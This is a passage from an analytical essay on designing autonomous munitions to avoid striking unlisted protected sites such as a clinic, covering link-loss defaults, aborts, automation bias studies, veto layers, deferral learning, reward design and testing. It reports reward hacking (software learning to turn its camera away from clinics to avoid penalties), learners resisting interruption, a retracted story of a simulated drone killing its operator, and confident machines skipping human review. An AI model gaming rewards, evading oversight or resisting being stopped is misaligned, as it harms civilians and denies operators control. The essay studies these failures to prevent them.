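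Ordinary drones already have such defaults. DeltaQuad's *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger*, a page from an uncrewed aircraft's manual, lists five: ignore the loss, circle, return, land at once, or shut down. The factory setting is to return after 60 seconds without a link. That is reasonable for a survey flight, but the munition in the example would reach the vehicle just as the timer ran out. The munition must start turning no later than 55 seconds after detection, so its default has to take effect by then.

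**Aborting** spares the clinic regardless of what caused the silence. The army loses the target for now, even if the operator was about to approve the strike.

If the weapon **holds until fuel runs low**, the link may return, the queue may go home, or the vehicle may drive somewhere emptier. Suppose the munition has 25 minutes of fuel, needs 10 to reach a safe place to come down and keeps 5 in reserve. It can then hold for 10 minutes. After that it still needs a default, which should be to abort, because running low on fuel gives it no information about who is in the building. Holding also keeps an armed aircraft over a neighbourhood, where someone may shoot it down.

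**Continuing** the attack when no reply arrives treats silence as consent. If an operator sees the patients and orders a stop but jamming blocks the message, the munition strikes anyway. This is hard to reconcile with the reason for pausing and with the American directive's requirement to obtain operator input. It can still be justified for a ship defending itself against an incoming missile, within limits that people approved beforehand.

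For the clinic, holding and then aborting is usually best if the munition can circle, and aborting at once is best if it cannot.

Commanders may object that an enemy who knew this would jam every link to keep its forces safe from attack. In an essay for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, the independent researcher Burak Oktenli replies that striking anyway does not defeat the jamming and "simply converts uncertainty into permission". He proposes deciding before the mission what a munition may still do without a link. It might lose permission to strike but keep permission to navigate, track the vehicle, relay data or return. Some types of target could stay eligible if several independent onboard sensors agreed. That exception would suit a warship at sea better than a vehicle beside a clinic, because the sensors' agreement about the target is not evidence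 about what is near it.

Oktenli is mainly concerned with what happens when the link comes back. Software that withdraws permission when the signal falls below a threshold may restore it as soon as the signal rises above it again, so a brief flicker could restart the attack. His rule is "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately." Before permission is restored, he would require sustained evidence, independent confirmation, fresh operator input or some combination of these. He would also tie each permission to the evidence that justified it. If the operator approved a strike after seeing an empty yard and the link then failed for five minutes, that approval should lapse, because people may have started queuing there in the meantime.

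### How well people judge under these conditions

All of this assumes that a person's answer is worth waiting for. A fair amount of evidence bears on that assumption, but none of it comes from tests of operators who had only seconds to decide about a possible clinic.

#### Deferring to the machine

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) studied automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. They gave 236 West Point cadets seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. The cadets then usually received a recommendation from what they believed was an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answers. The recommendation was sometimes wrong.

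In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9 percent for members of the public of similar age and education. The trial totals behind these percentages appear to include trials in which the advice was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the rates were about 8 percent for cadets and about 18 percent for the public.

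The study also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44 percent of trials. This figure probably overstates their distrust. The study counts advice as followed only if the cadet switched answers, and the number of trials suggests that it includes cases in which the cadet already agreed with the machine. If so, cadets who kept a correct answer were counted as rejecting the advice.

The cadets did much better than Holbrook and colleagues' participants, who usually changed their answers when a robot disagreed. The two studies measure slightly different things, but much of the gap is probably because the cadets could compare the picture with a guide, whereas Holbrook's participants had to rely on memory. An alert should therefore give the operator something to check, such as a clear image of the roof, rather than only a probability.

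Holbrook and colleagues report a mildly reassuring result, that participants who first identified a target as an ally were less likely to change their minds than those who first identified it as an enemy.

Other research suggests that professionals resist automation bias better than volunteers do. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the tasks. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did something close to their real job. The effect of time pressure is unclear. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work with AI, cites one experiment in which time pressure increased reliance on automation and another in which time pressure reduced it.

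Kahn and colleagues note that they tested only what people do with wrong advice and could not test whether people fail to act when the machine gives no warning. Failing to act is the more dangerous error for the clinic, because an operator who receives no alert may never look at the building.

#### Mistakes with and without a machine

Using records from real operations, CNA found that misidentification caused about half of all civilian casualties inflicted by American forces in Afghanistan. In Kunar province in 2011, soldiers who had come under attack every day for a week saw four figures on a ridge, apparently digging, one with what looked like a weapon on its back. They were girls cutting grass with sickles. The resulting attack killed one girl and wounded four.

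Soldiers also misidentify each other. In the major combat phase of the 2003 Iraq war, friendly fire caused 19 of 109 American casualties, or 17 percent. In one case, an early-warning aircraft had reported two returning Navy jets as friendly, but a Patriot air-defence system classified the lead jet as a ballistic missile. The operator ordered the launchers into operating mode without examining the track, and the system fired automatically a few seconds later, killing the pilot. Kahn and colleagues say the reverse error occurred aboard the Vincennes in 1988, when the crew rejected the combat system's correct identification of the airliner.

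These cases show that a person at the last step does not guarantee a good decision. Because they are all attacks that went wrong, they cannot show how often people err or whether a machine would have done better.

CNA proposes making decisions earlier. From 2009, the international force in Afghanistan began to study normal civilian activity before operations, plan alternatives to heavy weapons, and place snipers beforehand so that troops would need artillery and bombs less often. Civilian casualties fell, with no apparent loss of military effectiveness. Several things changed at once, so it is unclear how much each measure contributed. Earlier decisions help only with what planners can foresee, such as the clinic's daily queue, so the operator's last look is still necessary.

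#### AI-assisted strikes in Somalia

Project Maven's image-recognition software reached American forces in Somalia in December 2017. Airwars, a British group that records civilian harm, examined what happened next, and *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports no evidence that the software reduced harm. Airwars counted 64 alleged American strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before the software arrived, and 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths in the two years after, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

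Most of the increase in civilian deaths corresponds to the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 deaths reflect a higher average number of deaths per strike. The share of strikes that reportedly harmed civilians also rose, from about one in seven to more than one in five.

These figures cannot show that Maven caused the rise. Shortly before Maven arrived, the government loosened its rules for part of Somalia, which had required near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. People still made the decisions, so the figures are weak evidence about autonomous weapons. But they are evidence against the claim that software that finds more targets will by itself protect civilians.

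Shabibi also describes a 2019 case in Syria. During the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in a strike. The strike killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, who said they were farm workers driving home. The US military rejected his claim. If he was right, the software had correctly detected a vehicle, but nobody had established who was in it.

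#### A Ranger's account

In August 2009, Ray Ramos was leading a US Army Ranger platoon that had been in a firefight in Afghanistan for twenty hours. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they wounded two other Rangers.

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues that people should make lethal decisions in close ground combat, with AI merging sensor data and pointing out contradictions, because judging what a crouching child or a figure in a window is doing requires an understanding of context and intent. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work in open ocean or at high altitude.

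His own case is awkward evidence for this, since human judgment failed in it. It better supports his narrower suggestion about contradictions. The snipers and the machine-gunners agreed, but the intercepts may have led both to expect an enemy. A second operator who checks the clinic after hearing that it is a military building could be influenced in the same way. It would be safer for the second operator to look at the picture before hearing anyone else's conclusion. Ramos also told his commander at once that the decision had been his responsibility. Some people value human control because a person can take responsibility in this way, and that reason does not depend on error rates.

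### The last moment to abort

Past a certain point, even an immediate order cannot move the impact far enough. If a weapon can accelerate sideways at a constant rate *a* for *t* seconds, it shifts its point of impact by roughly ½*at*². At 10 metres per second squared, about the acceleration of gravity, the missile with 8 seconds left has these options:

| Time spent confirming the clinic | Time left to turn | Shift in the point of impact |
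|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 7 seconds | 245 m |
| 4 seconds | 4 seconds | 80 m |
| 6 seconds | 2 seconds | 20 m |

Halving the time left before impact cuts the distance the missile can shift its impact point to a quarter. A shift of 20 metres might take the missile from the vehicle into the clinic. The last moment to divert safely therefore depends on the warhead and the surroundings as well as the weapon's agility, and it comes earlier in a crowded street than in a desert. If that moment passes with no safe place in reach, the software should not divert the weapon blindly, because the original impact point may be the least harmful one left.

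The ICRC notes that stopping a machine immediately can be dangerous, as with a self-driving car on a busy motorway, and that an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. Designers therefore have to plan an abort as a manoeuvre with an end point.

### Where an aborted weapon goes

With a laser-guided weapon, the crew can sometimes move the laser spot to an empty place chosen beforehand, and the weapon follows it. An autonomous weapon could carry a list of such places. Somebody has to check them as carefully as targets, because a field that was empty in the planners' photograph may now have a farmer in it. At Grdelica, the controller would have had only a few seconds to steer the weapon to such a place.

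Automatic aborts are an established technology. The Harpy, for example, can abort an attack and return to its search, but only if the target radar's signal disappears. If the radar kept transmitting beside a clinic, nothing would trigger the abort.

Most other loitering munitions leave the decision to people. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, catalogued 24 types and found that manufacturers advertise most of these weapons as having an operator who authorises each strike and can "abort/wave-off" if conditions change. They warn that public information reveals little about how much control operators have in practice.

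According to published descriptions, the Anglo-French cruise missile Storm Shadow compares the scene ahead with a stored image of its target. If the two do not match and the risk to civilians is high, it can fly to a preselected crash point. This check could catch a navigation error, but it would not have helped at Minab if planners had stored a picture of the school, because the picture would have matched the scene.

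Some loitering munitions can return and land for reuse, which leaves nothing dangerous near the clinic. But the people who recover one have to approach an armed weapon. *L-297 Loitering Munitions*, a report by NATO's munitions safety centre (MSIAC), notes that no existing safety programme fits weapons that fly like drones, explode like missiles and may return to be recovered.

Israel's Delilah cannot be recovered, so it destroys itself after an abort. Self-destruction blows up the munition, whereas self-neutralisation disables the fuze but leaves the explosive inside, and self-deactivation makes the weapon inoperable when a part such as its battery runs out. Self-destruction leaves the least explosive behind but scatters debris. The other two methods avoid the blast but leave an object that someone has to clear.

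### The harm an abort can cause

Falling debris can kill people, and a battery or leftover fuel can start a fire. A warhead that fails to explode may later injure or kill someone who picks it up, such as a child.

False aborts multiply this danger. In the countryside example, only 95 of the detector's 2,093 flags were real. Suppose every flag made a munition crash and 5 percent of the warheads stayed live. That would leave about 105 live warheads on the ground, more than the 95 encounters in which a flag spared something protected. The 5 percent is illustrative, but whatever the actual rate, an abort should end the engagement and let the munition keep flying. The munition can leave the vehicle alone, continue its search elsewhere and then come down at a place planners have chosen.

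If the munition has to come down early, it should transmit its position and the state of its fuze, because without a record the people at the clinic may be the first to find it. Protocol V to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons already requires its parties to record, as far as practicable, information about explosive ordnance they have used or abandoned.

### Telling the other platforms

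Suppose the army launched four munitions into the same area. The first detects the crescent and aborts. Two minutes later, the second approaches the yard from the other side, where a wall hides the roof. It has the same target profile and the same incomplete mission data, so it attacks, and the first munition's abort has only delayed the strike.

The first munition therefore has to send the others the location, the time and what it detected, and they should treat the place as off limits until a person has looked at it. People should approve this rule before launch, as with other rules for withholding fire. A warning from any platform should restrain all of them, and a munition that finds no sign of a clinic should not be able to cancel another's warning, since it may have had a worse view.

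Sharing warnings also helps the operator. If four munitions flag the same building, the system can combine their pictures into one alert, so the operator spends 35 seconds answering instead of 140. The drawback is that if one munition misidentifies a painted shed as protected, the whole group stops. The operator can correct the error within a minute if the link works. Otherwise the group loses a target that a single munition making the same error would also have given up.

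Jamming may cut the links between platforms as well as the link to the operator. To prepare for this, planners can give each munition its own area, so that no munition can return to a vehicle that another has spared. If areas have to overlap, each munition needs a clear view of the target's surroundings before it strikes, and should abort if a wall blocks that view.

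## Training the behaviour

An officer could tell a munition's developers that their requirement is "Do not strike a hospital you were not told about." Any soldier would understand that, but the developers have to rewrite it entirely in terms of what the munition can measure or do, which loses some of the meaning.

### From a sentence to a specification

| Words | A version that software can apply | What the translation loses |
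|---|---|---|
| "a hospital" | Anything near the target that the detector rates at least 1 percent likely to be a medical site | A clinic in a private house, which the detector rates as a house |
| "strike" | The area in which the attack could injure people includes that object | Patients who die because the attack cut the clinic's electricity |
| "you were not told about" | According to the mission data, no person has assessed this object for this attack | A wrong entry, like the one that made the school at Minab part of a naval base |
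| "do not" | Pause if there is a link and enough time, otherwise abort | A lawful attack that a person would have approved |

The figure of 1 percent was nowhere in the officer's sentence, so someone has to choose it and answer for it.

The developers then need triggers, permitted responses and a default. For the munition over the yard, they might write:

- Triggers: a possible medical site, an unfamiliar object, a warning from another munition, or any part of the target's surroundings that no sensor has examined.
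- Permitted responses after a trigger: pause or abort. The munition may continue only if a person has approved this attack.
- Default: abort if a check gives no result or two instructions conflict.

The trigger about unexamined surroundings is easy to leave out. If the software records only whether it has found a clinic, it will store "no" for both an empty field and a yard hidden behind a high wall. It needs a third value, "not examined", for places like the yard.

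A list of triggers doesn't include the reason for the rule, so the munition will spare a bus full of patients only if a trigger covers it. A soldier who understands why hospitals are off limits will spare the bus too. Developers can write broader triggers, such as any occupied building, but these will cause more false aborts.

Grimal and Pollard (2021), in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, suggest dividing such decisions among several independent checks, each performing a single computation. Their proposal is for a machine that can refuse a person's unlawful order. The division would let a tester find out which check failed, but it wouldn't make the difficult checks any easier. The proposal includes a continuous proportionality assessment and a judgment on whether the person giving the order is acting out of revenge or self-preservation, both of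 which are harder to specify than a distance from a building.

Grimal and Pollard compare their machine to the anti-stall systems that correct pilots' errors, and acknowledge that a malfunctioning one led to the grounding of Boeing's 737 Max fleet in 2019. That is a good reason to let an override withhold force but never start an attack, because a fault could then make the weapon lose a target but not select a new one.

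### A layer that can only veto

Developers can leave the targeting software as it is and add a separate program that checks each proposed attack and can block it. The best-known early design is the ethical governor, which the roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology demonstrated in simulation in 2009. It works in four steps:

1. Sensors and mission data supply statements about the scene, such as "the target is near a medical facility".
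2. The governor compares them with prohibitions drawn from the law of war and the rules of engagement. If any prohibition applies, it blocks the attack.
3. It looks for an instruction that requires the attack, and blocks the attack if there is none.
4. It searches for the way of attacking that would cause the least harm, and blocks the attack if even that harm is too great for the target's importance.

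In one simulation, the governor stopped an aircraft from attacking enemy soldiers at a funeral, because the cemetery counted as a cultural site. In another, it found a way to attack a convoy without damaging a nearby hospital or block of flats, although the attack might have killed people in a parked taxi.

The taxi shows that the governor does much more than veto. Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, call the governor the most advanced prototype of a "maximally-just" machine, and argue that software that reasons about everything the law permits is prone to error. Their alternative, MinAI, only has to recognise protective emblems, protected places and signs of surrender. If one of these appears unexpectedly, the weapon overrides its order to attack, but it never decides that an attack is permissible.

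This is easier to build and to approve. If the layer misses the clinic, the munition strikes as it would have without the layer. The layer could still increase total harm if commanders trusted it and sent munitions into towns they would otherwise have avoided.

Galliott and Scholz limit the override to unexpected protected objects because combatants might display a false red cross to avert a lawful attack. They leave decisions about expected ones to the targeting process, outside the weapon. The mission data therefore have to mark which protected places a person has assessed for this attack, and a wrong mark would disable the override. In their design, a person also supplies the target. On an autonomous weapon, the layer would have to check targets that software had chosen, at locations nobody had looked at first.

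Both designs depend on accurate recognition, which Arkin's team stated as a major assumption. Galliott and Scholz want states to share images and software openly, so that poorer armies could afford the safeguard and more people could find its faults.

#### Learned estimates and written rules

In *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, Kwik, Zurek and van Engers (2022) describe a hybrid design in which the machine itself applies all the main legal tests. Learned networks list the possible attacks, predict their results, and score each result for military advantage and civilian harm. Written rules then test the scores. The proportionality rule, for example, divides expected civilian harm by expected military advantage and rejects the attack if the ratio exceeds a fixed limit.

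If the limit on the ratio of harm to advantage is 1, the software rejects an attack with a harm score of 6 and an advantage score of 4, because the ratio is 1.5. If the network mistakes the clinic for a warehouse and scores the harm at 1, the ratio falls to 0.25 and the software allows the attack. An investigator could see which rule the attack passed and with what scores, which is an improvement on a single opaque network. But the rule can't correct a wrong estimate, so the attack would still kill the patients.

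The networks would learn to score results from examples that people had labelled with numbers. Kwik and colleagues concede that human commanders don't represent advantage or harm as numbers, so it is unclear what the labels would measure.

One of their formulas also shows how translating a rule can change it. The law requires attackers to minimise civilian harm, but the formula selects the option with the lowest ratio of harm to advantage. An option with a harm of 10 and an advantage of 10 therefore beats one with a harm of 4 and an advantage of 3, even though it does more than twice as much harm. A commander might have good reasons to prefer it, but the formula always chooses it. Kwik and colleagues have proposed this design but have not built or tested it.

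### Learning when to ask a person

Developers can also train a classifier to recognise the cases it should pass to a human. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, describe the standard method:

1. Collect pictures together with the correct label and the answer that a person gave for each.
2. Give the network an extra output, "ask", next to "truck", "ambulance" and the other labels.
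3. During training, raise the score of the correct label for every picture, and raise the score of "ask" only when the person was right.
4. In use, follow whichever output scores highest.

The network learns to refer a decision to the operator when the operator is at least as likely to be right as its own best guess. The human answers used in training have to come from realistic conditions. Answers from rested analysts with sharp images would lead the network to overestimate the accuracy of an operator who has twenty seconds and a blurred video.

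The standard method counts every mistake equally, which is wrong for a weapon. If the network is 96 percent confident of "truck" and operators are right 95 percent of the time, it won't refer the case to them, even though a 4 percent chance of an ambulance is about 25 times the threshold for referral in the earlier cost example. Developers need a version that assigns different costs to different mistakes. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* describes methods that attach a cost to each expert in each case.

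Developers can train the classifier and the "ask" decision together, or keep an existing classifier fixed and train only the decision to ask. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* calls these single-stage and two-stage training. Two-stage training would suit an army that has already approved a classifier and doesn't want to change it, but the classifier can't get better at the cases it decides without asking.

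#### When the person gets tired

People's accuracy changes during a shift. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from about 83 percent in the early morning to 72 percent in the late morning. Their method feeds the network a record of whether the person's recent answers were right, so that it refers fewer cases to the person when they are doing badly. In tests with simulated experts, the method beat the standard one at classifying photographs, diagnosing chest X-rays and detecting hate speech.

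It would be hard to use on the munition, because the record requires someone to verify each answer soon afterwards. It may take months after a strike to establish what was in a building, and if the operator refuses a strike, perhaps nobody will ever check.

A worse problem is that a developer who borrowed the medical method unchanged would be training the munition to strike without asking when the operator is tired at the end of a long shift. The method gives more cases to the machine when the radiologist tires, because somebody has to make a diagnosis. Nobody has to attack the vehicle, so if the operator is too tired to judge the picture, the munition should send it to another operator or abort.

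### Rewards that teach the wrong lesson

In reinforcement learning, software tries actions in a simulation, receives points for the results, and adjusts itself to score more. *AGAMOTTO* (2026), a paper on military planning software, expects the points in such simulations to depend on control of terrain, destruction of enemies and friendly losses, a list that omits civilians.

Leaving protected people and places out of the scoring can make the software indifferent to them, and can even train it not to look for them. Suppose a munition earns 10 points for each completed strike and loses 2 for each flag it sends to the operator, because flags take up the operator's time. It makes 100 approaches, 5 of them beside a clinic. If it examines the surroundings, it flags all 5 clinics and 10 harmless buildings, and the operator approves only the 10 strikes beside the harmless buildings. It then completes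 95 strikes and scores 920. If it doesn't examine the surroundings, it sends no flags, completes all 100 strikes and scores 1,000.

| | Examines the surroundings | Keeps its camera on the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Completed strikes | 95 | 100 |
| Points from strikes | 950 | 1,000 |
| Points lost through flags | 30 | 0 |
| Total | 920 | 1,000 |
| Clinics struck | 0 | 5 |

Training will teach the software not to look, because it scores 80 more points that way. It can learn this without being told to attack clinics or having any concept of a clinic.

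Penalising the software for striking a clinic can make looking worthwhile, but the penalty needed depends on how common clinics are. Here any penalty above 16 points is enough, because 5 clinics at 16 points each cancel the 80-point gain from not looking. If only 1 approach in 1,000 is beside a clinic and the software still flags one harmless building in every ten approaches, looking loses about 210 points for each clinic it saves. A penalty of 50 points that worked in a simulated town would then teach the software to stop looking when it flies over countryside where clinics are that rare.

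The penalty also has to be calculated from the simulator's record of what was in each building. If the scoring program counts only the clinics that the munition's camera detected, the software can avoid the penalty by turning the camera away. Awarding points for each clinic spared creates a different problem, because the software could then gain points by seeking out clinics to spare.

A veto layer prevents these strikes only if the learned software can't control what the veto layer observes. If both use one camera and the learned software steers it, training can teach the software to point the camera where nothing will trigger a veto. The veto layer needs its own sensor or the ability to require a full scan around the target before every attack.

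#### The story of the drone and its operator

In 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a more dramatic version of this problem at a conference in London. In his account, a simulated drone earned points for destroying air-defence missiles, and it killed its operator when told not to attack. After the trainers took away points for killing the operator, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

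This never happened, even in a simulation. DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled drone* (2023) reported that Hamilton said he had misspoken and described the story as a thought experiment from outside the military. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* quotes his clarification: "We've never run that experiment."

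The scenario of a drone killing its operator still fairly illustrates how points can work against an operator's orders, but it needs a simulation in which the drone can attack its own side and happens to try it. Scharre told DefenseScoop that surprising behaviour in reinforcement learning usually comes from software following its instructions literally or exploiting flaws in its rewards. He gave the example of a program that learned to pause Tetris before the last brick fell, so that it never lost. A drone turning its camera away from a clinic is much closer to that example than to a drone killing its operator, and testers are less likely to notice it.

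### Limits that no reward can outweigh

Developers can also forbid some outcomes instead of penalising them. For *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning*, Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues (2026) trained software that plans air strikes and can recommend standing down. Its limits concern aircrew survival, fuel reserves and closed airspace, not civilians, but the paper shows that a limit of "at most 5 percent violations" can mean quite different things. In the paper's example, a planner faces two equally common situations, A and B, and has three options.

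| Option | Reward | Violations in A | Violations in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky plan | 1.0 | 60% | 60% |
| Cautious plan | 0.8 | 0% | 10% |
| Defer | 0.3 | 0% | 0% |

If the limit applies to the average, the cautious plan is acceptable everywhere, because its violation rates of 0 and 10 percent average 5. If it applies to each situation, the planner has to defer in B. If A is open country, B is a town, and each violation is a strike on something protected, the average limit would let the munition violate at twice the 5 percent limit in the town, as long as it made no such strikes in open country.

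Bagci and colleagues compared seven learning methods in a wargame simulator, giving each 8,000 practice missions. A common method without constraints earned the most points but violated a limit in 44 percent of its test missions. A method that constrained the average violation rate could meet its overall target and still violate a limit almost four times as often as allowed in a single scenario. Their own method first trains a model to predict violations, then lets the planner choose only among plans that the model rates as safe enough. It was the only method whose estimated violation rate stayed within 5 percent in every scenario, and it earned about as many points as the best of the other constrained methods.

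The safety of this method depends on the model that predicts violations. A model that had never encountered a makeshift clinic might rate an attack beside one as safe. The software also has to gather evidence before it can accept a plan. It needs at least 59 trials without a violation to show with 95 percent confidence that a plan violates a limit at most 5 percent of the time. A maximum of 0.1 percent, which would be more fitting for strikes on clinics, requires about 3,000 such trials.

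Software that avoids every doubtful plan never collects those trials. It defers every time and has a perfect safety record, but Bagci and colleagues point out that the record doesn't show whether an acceptable plan existed. This failure is tolerable for the clinic, but it becomes dangerous if commanders later decide that the munition is useless and have the limit removed.

### Stopping a machine that is still learning

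Operators will interrupt the munition during training, and the interruptions can affect what it learns. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a robot that gets more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them indoors. When it rains, which is half the time, a person switches the robot off and carries it in. The robot gets no reward for those trips, so it has an unintended incentive to stay indoors. A munition that loses reward at every pause could similarly learn to send fewer flags, or to search where the link is poor.

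Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if, despite interruptions, it ends up acting as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. Whether it does depends on how the learning method values actions. Q-learning uses the value of the best available next action. Sarsa, a similar method, uses the value of the action that actually came next, including a stop that an operator imposed, so repeated stops lower its estimate of everything leading up to them. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa becomes so after a simple change.

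The proof requires a finite set of situations, each reachable from every other, and a learner that tries every action in every situation infinitely often. For the learner to do this, some of the operator's stops must fail to take effect during training, although the share that fails shrinks towards zero. That is acceptable only in a simulation. The result also doesn't automatically apply to other methods. PPO, which Bagci and colleagues build on, learns from the actions it actually takes, as Sarsa does.

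Even where the result holds, safe interruptibility only keeps the munition from learning to avoid being stopped. The munition still doesn't learn from the stops that it should spare clinics. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designer has already written a correct reward. If the reward omits clinics, the munition will head for the vehicle beside the clinic every time, and someone will have to stop it.

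### Why uncertainty gives a machine reason to wait

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats a human's decision to stop a robot as information about what the human wants. The robot's goal is to do what the human wants, but it has incomplete information about what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to allow or forbid it.

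Suppose a strike has a 99.9 percent chance of being worth 10 points to the human and a 0.1 percent chance of hitting a clinic, at −1,000. Acting at once is worth 8.99 points on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 9.99, because the human allows the good strikes and stops the bad ones. Writing U for the value of the action, the gain from waiting over the better of the other two options is

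E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0),

where E means the average over what the robot considers possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this is never negative if the human always chooses correctly, and is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

The result weakens quickly once the operator makes mistakes. If the operator wrongly refuses 20 percent of good strikes, waiting is worth only 7.99, and the robot does better by acting at once. If the robot is certain that the strike is good, any chance of a wrong refusal makes acting at once the better choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defend this behaviour in some cases, arguing that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. In a munition it is alarming, because software that has confidently mistaken a clinic for a warehouse has the least incentive to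 wait for the operator.

This game also assumes that the human has all the relevant information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) removes that assumption. In its example, a user wants an assistant program to delete some files. Only the user knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the assistant knows which version the deletion code suits. If the assistant always asks, a user on the old system has to refuse every time, because the wrong code would crash the computer, and the average payoff is 1. If the assistant runs the old system's code without asking and asks only about the other kind, the average is 1.75. So even an assistant that fully shares the user's goals can do better by sometimes not asking.

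The munition and its operator also have different information, since the munition has the camera and the operator may know about a ceasefire. Garber and colleagues proved that giving the operator more information can make the machine wait less for the operator's decision. But if the machine can pass on everything it has observed, leaving the decision to the human is as good as any other arrangement, which is another reason to send the operator the full picture of the yard. The proof assumes that the human is rational, can be consulted without any drawback and decides only once. None of these assumptions holds for an operator who has sixty seconds to respond.

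These results all concern a machine that calculates whether waiting is worthwhile. A designer can instead make the pause a fixed rule that the learned software cannot change. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) comes close to this in theory by treating a shutdown command as an emergency stop whose value doesn't depend on the machine's task. It also requires that the machine neither block the stop nor deliberately trigger it. The condition against triggering it matters for a munition that could earn points by aborting.

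### What to put in the training data

Every method above needs examples of protected places, and the places most likely to be missing from mission data are also likely to be missing from training data. Devitt and colleagues note that medical facilities in a war may occupy tents or buildings that were never hospitals. A school may be a concrete block with a playground in one country and a single rented room in another. A network trained mostly on buildings from one region will probably fail to recognise protected places in another, so developers need pictures from wherever the army intends to use the munition, taken with the same kind of sensor. They also need to keep collecting pictures during a war, because clinics move and change.

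#### Rare types

If 50 of 100,000 training pictures show a mobile clinic, a network that never labels anything a clinic is 99.95 percent accurate. Developers commonly correct for this by showing the network the rare type more often, but that inflates its scores for that type. Suppose half the training pictures show clinics, but only one building in 1,000 in the search area is a clinic. A score of 90 percent then corresponds to a real probability of about 0.9 percent. Using the raw score in the cost rule would make the munition abort almost everywhere. Developers therefore have to adjust the scores to match how common clinics are in the search area, which differs between town and countryside.

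#### Staged and synthetic scenes

Real pictures of surrendering soldiers or of ambulances beside missile launchers are scarce, so developers stage them with actors and borrowed vehicles. If they film every clinic on the same training ground, the network may learn to recognise the ground instead of the clinic, as happened with the radar images of vehicles. Filming each place twice, with and without the tent, the emblem or the queue, is a sensible precaution because the same background then appears in both kinds of picture.

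Computer-generated scenes are cheaper and can cover more situations, but they don't reliably help. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) summarises a doctoral thesis in which artificial data improved performance under some conditions and degraded it under others. The thesis dealt with flight manoeuvres, so it doesn't show how many artificial clinics a developer should add. Its mixed results do suggest checking each batch of artificial scenes against real pictures before keeping it.

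#### Withholding types and entries on purpose

To train a network to answer "unknown", developers need examples of objects it has no label for. They might leave mobile X-ray units and tent schools out of the labelled types, train the "unknown" answer on the X-ray units, and save the tent schools for testing. If they also train on the tent schools, the test no longer shows how the network handles unfamiliar objects. The munition will be worse at recognising whatever types they withhold. Developers can reduce that loss by withholding a few types during development and restoring most of them in the final version, but that version is a different network and needs its own test.

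Developers should withhold some mission data during training. In a simulation where the no-strike list is always complete, a missing entry always means that nothing protected is there. The software will learn to rely on the list and ignore the camera, which is the wrong habit when a real list omits a clinic. The simulator should therefore delete some entries, leave others at an old address, label some clinics as warehouses, and send medical convoys into the area after launch. The scoring program needs the true positions, but the munition must never receive them.

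## Testing the behaviour and judging the evidence

Developers can delete no-strike entries during training so that the munition learns to look for clinics itself. Testers can check whether it has learned this with a withheld-entity test. They put a clinic beside the target, leave the clinic out of the mission data, and record whether the munition aborts, pauses or continues.

Nobody appears to have published such a test of a real weapon. The closest public experiment is a simulation in Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh's *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026). Drones directed by language models had to ram intruding drones before the intruders reached a protected area. In some runs, a bird and two civilian drones also flew in, and the models received a picture of every object. Two teams using a more capable model, GPT-6.1 Sol, lost no drones to birds or civilian drones in 10 runs. Three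 teams using a cheaper model lost 12 in 15 runs, 11 of them by hitting civilian drones.

This was easier than the clinic case because the instructions warned the models that not every object was an intruder. It exposed a design fault that testers should look for. In one version, the model could lower the priority of chasing a civilian drone but could not rule out the chase, so a correct judgment did not guarantee the drone's safety.

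### Matched runs

A munition that turns away from the clinic may be reacting to something irrelevant, such as glare from the roof. To find out, testers repeat the flight with the same target, light and approach, and change only what stands beside the target or what the mission data contain.

| Beside the target | Mission data | Passing response |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic | No entry | Pause or abort |
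| Clinic | Wrong entry, calling it a warehouse | Pause or abort |
| Clinic | Correct entry | No attack |
| Open ground | No entry | Continue |

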